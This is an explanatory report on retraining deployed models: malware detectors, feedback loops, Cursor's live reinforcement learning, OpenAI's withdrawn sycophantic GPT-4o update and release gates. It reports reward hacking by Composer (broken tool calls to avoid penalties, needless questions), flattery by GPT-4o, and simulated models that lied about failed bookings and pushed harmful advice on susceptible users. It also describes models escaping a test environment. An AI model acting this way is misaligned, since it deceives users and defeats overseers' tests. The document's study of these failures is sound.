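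In the older dataset, 200 labels cover between 4% and 9% of an average month's apps, depending on the year. With that budget, the detector missed 9.4% of malware, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier method and 38% for a detector that was never updated. On the newer apps, increasing the budget from 50 to 200 labels made almost no difference to how much malware the detector missed. A team would have to try several budgets on its own data before deciding how many analysts it needs.

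These results depend on better labels than real analysts could provide. Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts with verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. They used verdicts from long after each app appeared, on the assumption that verdicts become correct over time, but made them available in the month the app appeared. *Differential Training* (2021) reports that 5,310 of 50,000 randomly chosen apps had a different VirusTotal label in July 2018 than in July 2016. An analyst working in 2016 could easily have given some of those apps the earlier label.

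### Newer ways to use both kinds of label

More recent systems try to prevent self-poisoning or combine pseudo-labels with a few human labels. *MORPH* does both. It keeps the original human labels in the training data and adds pseudo-labels from a neural network. When the researchers alternated monthly updates between 100 analyst labels and pseudo-labels, performance stayed about the same as with analyst labels every month, and analysts had half as much to label. Adding pseudo-labels to the method of Chen and colleagues, with 100 human labels a month, raised F1 by 3.46%. The human labels also limited self-poisoning.

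*MORPH* also notes that pseudo-labels cannot handle a new malware family that looks completely different from anything in the training data. The detector may label every example incorrectly, so the next version has nothing correct to learn from. Someone has to find and label some of these apps first.

Alam and colleagues use separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless apps. Malware changes faster, so detectors' confidence scores for it are usually lower, and a single high threshold would exclude too many malicious apps. They also train on blends of pairs of apps, a technique called mixup, which helps the model's confidence match how often it is right. They report better results than competing methods on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF files, though the approach still relies on gradual change.

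*LFreeDA* (2025), a system for Windows malware, avoids repeated rounds of learning from its own labels. The model that produces the pseudo-labels trains on old labelled programs and new unlabelled ones together to find features common to both. One month's wrong labels are then less likely to cause more wrong labels the next month.

Researchers are also reconsidering which apps people should label. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder (2026) point out that recent systems commonly choose the apps closest to the boundary between malware and harmless apps, although there is no theoretical reason to expect that labeling these apps will help the model adapt. A new malware family that the detector confidently classifies as harmless could lie far from that boundary, so analysts would never see it.

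The newer results need independent checks. Tegegn and Rubin (2026) note that papers introducing malware detectors often report an F1 of around 95%, although earlier research has found wrong labels and duplicate apps in such evaluations. DroidEvolver's original score was also about 95%, and Kan and colleagues published their re-test two years later.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Recorded outcomes are not necessarily safer than pseudo-labels. A model produces pseudo-labels directly, but it can also influence recorded outcomes if people act on its predictions.

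Consider a hospital that sees 1,000 patients a month with a certain pattern of test results. Without early treatment, 40% of them deteriorate, and with it only 10% do. The hospital trains a model on records from before it offered the treatment. Staff treat every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20% and nobody else. Each month, the hospital retrains the model on the latest month's patients, using their test results and outcomes but not their treatment:

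| Model version | Predicted risk | Staff response | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Treat | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | Do not treat | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Treat | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | Do not treat | 400 |

The second version trains on patients who did well because they received treatment, so it predicts that such patients are safe. Staff stop treating them, and 300 more patients deteriorate. The third version trains on these outcomes and issues warnings again, and the cycle repeats.

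Testing would not prevent this. On the latest month's records, version 1 predicts a risk of 40% and version 2 predicts 10%, which is the share of patients who actually deteriorated. Version 2 therefore looks much better and would probably pass an automatic test, and a doctor who saw only these figures would probably approve it too. A drift alarm that compares predicted and actual outcomes, like the one Levy and colleagues used, would trigger this same harmful update. Their simulation could not reveal the problem because no doctor had acted on the predictions.

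*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-negating feedback loop, in which people respond to a prediction by preventing the outcome, so later versions of the model are trained on fewer examples of it. It also describes a loop in lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it approves the loan. If the model wrongly rejects a group of good customers, the bank never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. The fraud investigators' labels have a similar gap.

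It is less clear how often this happens in hospitals. According to *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018), researchers had noted feedback loops in predictive policing but had not yet observed them in healthcare. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to unintended loops in which a model changes future data and later models get worse. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) describes how diagnostic decisions made with a model enter the clinical records used to train later models.

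Training on all past months instead of only the latest one would slow the cycle in the example but not end it. The first four versions would predict risks of 40%, 25%, 20% and 17.5%, so the warnings would stop with version 4 instead of version 2. After that, the prediction would fluctuate around 20% by smaller and smaller amounts, and over the long run staff would leave patients untreated in about one month in three. The prediction would match neither the 40% risk without treatment nor the 10% risk with it.

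Recording treatment and adding it to the inputs is a better solution, since the model can then estimate risk with and without treatment separately. But if staff treat every patient at risk, the model has no recent untreated patients to learn from, and its estimate of untreated risk gradually goes out of date.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appear after an organisation deploys that model. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on a case z. Each retrain finds the parameters that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous model:

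θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

E is the average over cases, and argmin means the value of θ that makes this average smallest. The process has settled when retraining returns the model already in use. That model is a fixed point, and the theory calls it performatively stable:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

Repeated retraining is certain to approach a single stable model if

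ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ around its best value, so that there is one best answer. People's response to the model also has to be weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Under these conditions, each retrain multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If that ratio is 0.5, ten retrains shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

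A gentler version of the hospital example meets the condition. Suppose staff treat more patients as the predicted risk rises, so that the share who deteriorate is

observed rate = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk

If the model first predicts 40%, the next four versions predict 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions approach 26.7%. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the theory guarantees this convergence.

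The original example does not meet the condition because the share of patients who deteriorate jumps by 30 percentage points when the predicted risk crosses 20%. A tiny change in the model can therefore cause a large change in the data, and no value of ε is big enough. *Performative Prediction* has a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Strict cut-offs are common, for example when a bank rejects every applicant below a certain score.

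According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the guarantee disappears if any of the assumptions fails. Even if they all hold, the model only gets closer and closer to the stable point, so operators have to decide when the changes are small enough to stop retraining. Neural networks generally lack the single-valley shape that the theorem needs. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the theory so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that including data from earlier rounds of retraining leads to a stable model in a wider range of problems, and report faster convergence in experiments.

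A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it creates. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Repeated retraining is still guaranteed to converge in that range, so it leads to the worst model.

In the gentler hospital example, the stable model predicts a risk of 26.7% and 26.7% of patients deteriorate, so it appears perfectly calibrated. A model that predicted 40% would look badly miscalibrated, because it would prompt more treatment and only 20% of patients would deteriorate. The hospital has to choose between accurate predictions and fewer patients deteriorating, because retraining for accuracy alone does not serve the second aim.

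### Why human labels also go wrong

Human labels avoid self-poisoning only if people judge the cases independently and well. The first obstacles are cost and delay. Alam and colleagues describe long queues for automated malware analysis, which runs each program in an isolated environment, and an even greater shortage of human analysts. Users remain exposed to new malware while labels are delayed. Hospitals face a similar shortage because few doctors have time to review old records.

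New kinds of malware are also difficult for existing antivirus programs, whose verdicts often serve as a cheap substitute for analysts' labels. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* introduces MalCleanse, a tool that looks for mislabeled emerging malware. It reduced these label errors by about 26%, so most of them remained. Drift therefore tends to make labels less reliable just when retraining is most needed.

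Experts can disagree about the same case, and a high overall rate of agreement can hide this. Suppose two analysts each examine the same 1,000 apps and flag 50 as malware. If they agree on 95% of the apps, they flagged only 25 of the same ones, so each analyst disagrees with half of the other's malware labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is only 0.47 here, where 1 means complete agreement. A model trained on one analyst's labels would learn that analyst's habits as well as the features of malware.

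Many labelling tools show the model's suggestion first and ask a person to confirm or change it. This saves time, but people tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the analyst corrects 60% of its mistakes without changing any correct suggestions. Then 4% of the final labels are wrong, and each wrong label repeats a mistake the model already makes, so retraining reinforces it. An analyst who works without suggestions might also get 4% wrong, but those mistakes are less likely to match the model's. Chen and colleagues could not measure the size of this effect because their simulated analysts never saw a suggestion.

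People outside the organisation can also corrupt labels on purpose. Anyone who can influence the incoming data may be able to influence the next model, an attack called data poisoning. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could manipulate the crowd-sourced antivirus labels that many malware detectors depend on. Fast automatic retraining leaves less time to notice such an attack. A person who approves each new version may also miss it if the overall test results look normal.

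### Which safeguards address which failure

No safeguard protects against all of these failures, and each has a cost:

| Failure | Safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns from its own mistakes | Keep trusted human labels in the training data and check a random sample of pseudo-labels | Old labels do not cover new kinds of case |
| Treatment hides a patient's risk | Record treatments and withhold the model's warning in a few random cases | Some of these patients may come to harm |
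| Only approved loans or investigated payments get reliable labels | Approve or investigate a few cases at random | Some loans fail and some checks find nothing |
| Analysts copy the model's suggestions | Ask for their verdict before showing the suggestion | Labelling takes longer |
| Analysts disagree | Have two people label some of the same cases and discuss the differences | These cases take twice the work |
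| Someone corrupts the data on purpose | Track where data come from, limit the influence of any one source and test on trusted cases | Trusted cases go out of date |

Random checks are important because they can catch the model's confident mistakes, which are not among its most uncertain cases. Suppose a team can label 200 apps a month and uses 40 of those labels on randomly chosen apps that the model has labelled harmless. If 5% of these apps are malicious, the team has an 87% chance of finding at least one that month (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If only 1% are malicious, the chance is 33%, so it might take several months to notice the problem. The other 160 labels can go to the apps with the most uncertain predictions.

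Withholding some of a model's warnings is a harder decision. In the first hospital example, the hospital could withhold warnings for 50 randomly chosen patients out of 1,000. About 20 of them would deteriorate, instead of about five with treatment, causing around 15 extra cases a month. The hospital could then estimate the untreated risk to within a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 40% from 10%. Without this safeguard, the retraining cycle causes 300 extra cases every second month.

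The calculation assumes that doctors treat only patients for whom the software issues a warning. In practice, doctors would recognise many of the other patients who need treatment, which would reduce both the harm and the amount the hospital learns. A hospital might also withhold warnings only from patients whose predicted risk is close to the cut-off, where the benefit of treatment is least certain. The software can choose the patients at random each month, but people have to decide beforehand whether the experiment is acceptable and when to stop it.

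## Retraining language models on users' behaviour

A fraud team may wait a month for its labels, but a company that runs a chatbot or coding assistant often sees within the hour whether a user kept an answer, rewrote it or complained. The company can collect huge numbers of these reactions at almost no cost. However, they only show whether the user was satisfied at that moment, and a satisfied user may have received a wrong or harmful answer.

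Companies train models on users' reactions through reinforcement learning. Software scores each output with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If an unwanted behaviour earns a high reward, training makes it more common too, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor sells a code editor with its own language models built in. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

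0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

To raise the average reward J, the software estimates its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises it fastest:

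∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model with parameters θ makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. E is the average over suggestions made by the current version of the model. Once the parameters change, users' reactions to the old version no longer fit the formula, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to collect data for the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

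This makes human approval more disruptive than for a fraud model. A bank can hold back a candidate model for weeks while card payments keep supplying labels. If Cursor held one back for a week, it would have no fresh training data of the right kind that week.

Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This means that, for the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

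### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, a larger Cursor model, is an agent. It carries out a programming task over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company also trains Composer on real users:

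1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from these sessions into rewards.
3. Software calculates how to adjust all the model's parameters and applies the changes.
4. The new version, called a checkpoint, goes through test suites that look for significant regressions. One of them is CursorBench.
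5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

The company ran an A/B test of the approach on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that agents' edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the post leaves out the number of users, the starting rates, the margins of error and whether the percentages are relative changes.

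Software can detect improvements this small more easily than people can. Suppose the share of replies that led to a dissatisfied follow-up fell from 10% to 9.69%, a relative fall of 3.13%. A standard test would need roughly 140,000 replies from each version to detect the difference reliably. Someone comparing a few hundred conversations would have almost no chance of noticing it.

Live training also has drawbacks. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a real user provides only one. A bad attempt in the live product also affects a customer, whereas in a simulation it just wastes some computing time.

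### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking in Composer. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

An example shows why this raised the model's expected reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6 (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1). A broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so it is the better option.

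Discarded examples can't directly reinforce anything, so the broken calls probably spread indirectly. Each failed attempt made valid attempts at similar tasks less likely, which left more probability for every other output, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt at −0.6 is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

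In the other case, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so a risky edit could lower its score, but a question could not, because it contained no code. Asking can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward was flawed and kept favouring questions however rarely the model edited anything. Staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. The post does not give the new formula.

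Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but its designers wanted the model to stay silent when it was unsure. When Composer avoided penalties in a similar way, users didn't get the code they had asked for.

Needless questions can raise the share of edits that users keep, which looks like evidence of quality. Suppose users make 1,000 requests and keep 95% of the edits on the 800 easy ones and 50% on the 200 risky ones. They keep 860 edits, or 86%. If the model asks a question instead of editing in half of the risky cases, users keep 810 of 900 edits, or 90%. The rate rises by four percentage points, but users get 50 fewer useful edits. Cursor's reported gain in edits kept may have nothing to do with this effect, but the rate needs to be read alongside the number of edits.

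Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to finish their work notice when a model is not helping. This is plausible for a broken command or a pointless question, but less so for code that works but contains a security hole, since the user may keep it and give the model a good score.

### What people still decide at Cursor

In every cycle, software collects users' reactions and updates the model's parameters. People define the reward, decide which examples to discard, choose the tests, and correct the reward when the model exploits it. They also decide when a model is good enough to start learning from users. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says on the Sequoia Capital podcast that people will not use a bad model, so it would get no useful feedback.

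Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor deploys a checkpoint if its test results are good, but they do not say whether a person checks those results each time. If nobody does, the routine cycles are fully automated. A human reviewer would have a few minutes or hours, several times a day, to judge a model whose parameters have all changed. People choose the reward in either case, and that choice probably affects users more than any single approval.

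The details of the reward are secret, however, so outsiders cannot examine it. Cassano describes the live training signals only as signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output.

### GPT-4o and the April 2025 update

OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT much less often than Cursor updates Composer, and people decide whether to release each update. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In April 2025, it withdrew one of them because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

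OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and reviews model updates. Staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate. Reinforcement learning uses a weighted mix of rewards for, among other things, answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations.

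Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the total reward is

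R = (1 − w) · main reward + w · approval

Flattery scores higher than honesty once w, the total weight on signals that favour agreeable answers, exceeds 0.4. Suppose two teams each add such a signal with a weight of 0.25. With only one of the signals, honesty scores 0.75 and flattery 0.675. With both, w is 0.5 and flattery wins by 0.75 to 0.70, which the teams would not discover by testing each signal separately.

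### A warning before the release

The candidate's results generally looked good in offline evaluations, OpenAI's term for automated tests on fixed sets of questions. The small number of users who tried the candidate in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers who talked to it said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were working on related problems.

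The numbers were favourable, but some of the company's experts felt uneasy about the update. The company released it because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details that partly conflict with this account. According to the article, staff knew the candidate as HH, and it stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

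OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test finding. They agree on the main point that people in the review process noticed something wrong, but the decision followed the metrics.

The testers had checked the model and had doubts, but the process had no rule that allowed unquantified doubts to stop a release. This differs from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. The testers' warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, and a company that blocked every update its testers were uneasy about would lose some useful ones.

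### Four days to reverse it

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also acknowledged more serious problems, such as the chatbot validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

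By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they reduced much of the problem without retraining by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they do not attribute these to HH, which was the default for only a few days.

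OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination (making things up), deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Before the incident, it had used evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, so a poor result did not automatically stop a release. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a candidate before release.

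### When training singles out susceptible users

The April update flattered so many users that complaints appeared within days. A model that misled only a few people would be harder to detect. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations how such a model could arise.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its responses as those users might, and the software trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The settings included therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour and political questions. The researchers prepared about 128,000 different conversation openings.

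Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error led to bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted approval.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such responses. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only a small share of users reward them. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the model was not told directly that these users were gullible.

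Standard tests did not detect the harmful advice. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A person reading random conversations could also miss it, since a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible users. The model's written reasoning could mislead a reviewer too, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user.

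The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests, which could give a reviewer false confidence. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and began to talk them out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

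No real people took part, and the researchers built situations in which harmful answers earned good ratings. The experiments therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users would give it. Similar effects also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people and found that training on human ratings could teach models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions.

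The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from a real product that rewarding approval can increase flattery, although nobody has shown that the updated model targeted susceptible users. Reward hacking also continued in training that did not rely on users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted software feature. In one case, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such shortcuts using monitoring tools that use AI agents.

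### What a release gate could have caught

A release gate would have caught Composer's broken tool calls if it had counted them. A test that measured only completed tasks could easily have missed them, because the model issued them mostly on tasks it was likely to fail anyway, so they would barely have lowered its score.

A test that gave the model clear instructions and measured how often it made an edit would detect needless questions. However, comparing each new version only with the incumbent could miss a gradual decline. Suppose a gate allows the edit rate to fall by up to 2% from the incumbent's level, and each new version edits 1% less often than the one before. Every version passes, but a five-hour cycle produces about 34 versions a week, so the rate falls by 29% in a week (1 − 0.99³⁴). Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version as well would expose the decline within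 a day.

The sycophancy test that GPT-4o lacked was technically feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. A simple version could give the model a plainly bad business plan and check whether it praises the plan, or ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and check whether the answer changes. Since the model already in use was somewhat sycophantic, the new one would have to meet a fixed standard rather than just match the old one. OpenAI would also have had to treat a failure as a reason to stop the release.

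More A/B testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The test measured ratings and usage, and users' ratings were also part of the reward, so the update had been trained on something close to what the test measured. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's, that has the same weakness. The system trains a model on whether users accept its suggestions, then deploys the model if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. The test can confirm that training raised the acceptance rate, but not whether that was the right target.

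The targeted manipulation in the simulations would be the hardest to catch. Williams and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge could recognise openly harmful responses but often missed subtle ones. The judge also needs conversations like those used in training, because ordinary test questions may never trigger the behaviour. A gate would therefore need separate results for potentially vulnerable users, so someone would have to decide beforehand who they might be.

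### Stopping the whole loop

Some failures happen before any candidate model reaches a release gate. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

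OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. The reasons were security and alignment (whether models behave as intended), rather than problems with user feedback. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

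This was a human decision about whether training should continue at all. Rejecting one candidate would have left the same training process running in the same insecure environment. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the expanded monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their outputs.

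OpenAI also changed what happens when staff are unsure. If the monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In April 2025, by contrast, the testers' unresolved doubts about GPT-4o did not delay its release.

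## Automatic tests that decide whether a new version goes live

A release gate's automatic tests could have caught some of the failures at Cursor and OpenAI before they reached users. A gate takes minutes, applies the same rules every time and lets a team retrain a model without a person approving each version. How well it works depends mostly on the number and age of its test cases and how often the team has already used them.

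### The steps of a gate

A typical gate works like this:

1. The team fixes the tests and pass marks before training starts.
2. Software runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same recent cases, which neither has trained on, and compares their scores.
3. It repeats the comparison for each critical class, meaning a kind of case where mistakes are expensive, and for subgroups such as age groups.
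4. It runs both models on a fixed test set that never enters the training data.
5. If any test fails, the gate vetoes the candidate and the incumbent stays in service.

Setting the pass mark before seeing the results matters because a team could otherwise always choose one that its new version meets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calls choosing it afterwards "a reward hack on yourself".

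The third step is necessary because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose 5% of the documents a bank receives are court orders. A candidate that is two percentage points better on everything else and 20 points worse on court orders still raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20), so a gate that checked only the average would release it.

### SIFT, a classifier with a veto

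*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a document classifier sold by the software company FlowX.AI. SIFT retrains itself, and each new version must pass automatic tests before it goes live. A small, cheap model sorts incoming pages. When its confidence is low, a language model acting as a judge classifies the page instead, and the judge's confident answers become pseudo-labels for training the next version. Retraining starts when enough new labels have accumulated, when the model reaches a certain age, or when its average confidence drifts.

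The gate uses F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The operator lists the critical classes, such as non-disclosure agreements. A candidate fails if its F1 on any of them is lower than the incumbent's. It also fails if overall accuracy or critical-class F1 drops on a "golden set" of example documents that never enter the training data. If the candidate passes both checks and meets any required improvement in accuracy, the software can release it. Otherwise a person reviews it. SIFT is therefore a shared arrangement, although a person sees only the candidates that the tests hold back.

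Răduță and colleagues tested the gate on AG News, a public collection of news stories in four classes, and treated Business as the critical class. They deliberately began with a weak model, trained on 1,200 stories, which classified 66.1% of 1,000 test stories correctly and had an F1 of 0.609 on Business. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, separately labelled the uncertain stories in a pool of 800 others, and the researchers trained one candidate on each set of labels. Although the language models mislabelled about one in six of the uncertain test stories, both candidates improved on the original model, with 71.8% accuracy and Business F1 scores of 0.694 and 0.693. The gate accepted both.

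For a third candidate, the researchers simulated a labelling fault by giving 60% of the Business stories a wrong label. Its F1 on Business fell to 0.345, and the gate rejected it.

The experiment confirms that the veto works, but it was an easy test, run by the company that sells the product. Any pass mark between 0.35 and 0.69 would have produced the same three decisions. The same kind of classifier reached 91% accuracy when trained on the full AG News data, and at that level retraining is more likely to change accuracy by a point or two than by 26. Răduță and colleagues also describe the gate blocking a two-point fall on non-disclosure agreements, but they invented that example to illustrate the mechanism.

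The paper acknowledges that the gate was not tested under drift. It also says that if the operator declares no critical class, any successful training run leads to a release. A missing line in a settings file could therefore remove much of the protection. The paper claims that the gate turns monthly retraining without a human "from reckless into routine", but three candidates are too few to establish that.

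### Why small test sets mislead

Suppose the incumbent finds 90% of the cases in a critical class, and the test set contains 100 such cases. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A candidate that is really two points worse may easily score higher.

Testing both models on the same cases helps, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b is the number of cases that only the incumbent got right and c the number that only the candidate got right, the test calculates

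(b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test compares two models on the same cases by calculating (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of cases only the incumbent gets right and c is the number only the candidate gets right. If the models were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose the incumbent alone is right on 4% of cases in the critical class and the candidate alone on 2%. With 100 cases, b and c are typically 4 and 2, which gives 0.67, well below the threshold. With 1,000 cases, they are typically 40 and 20, which gives 6.67. A team needs roughly 1,200 cases from the critical class to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss. If that class makes up 5% of all documents, finding that many means labeling about 24,000 random documents.

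With few cases, the evidence is often unclear, so the result depends heavily on the gate's default. A gate can accept every candidate unless the data clearly show a loss. With 100 cases and the figures above, it would catch the two-point loss only about 15% of the time, so it would release most candidates. A gate that instead requires the data to clearly rule out a two-point loss would accept an equally good candidate only about 15% of the time. It would usually keep the incumbent and incur the staleness loss.

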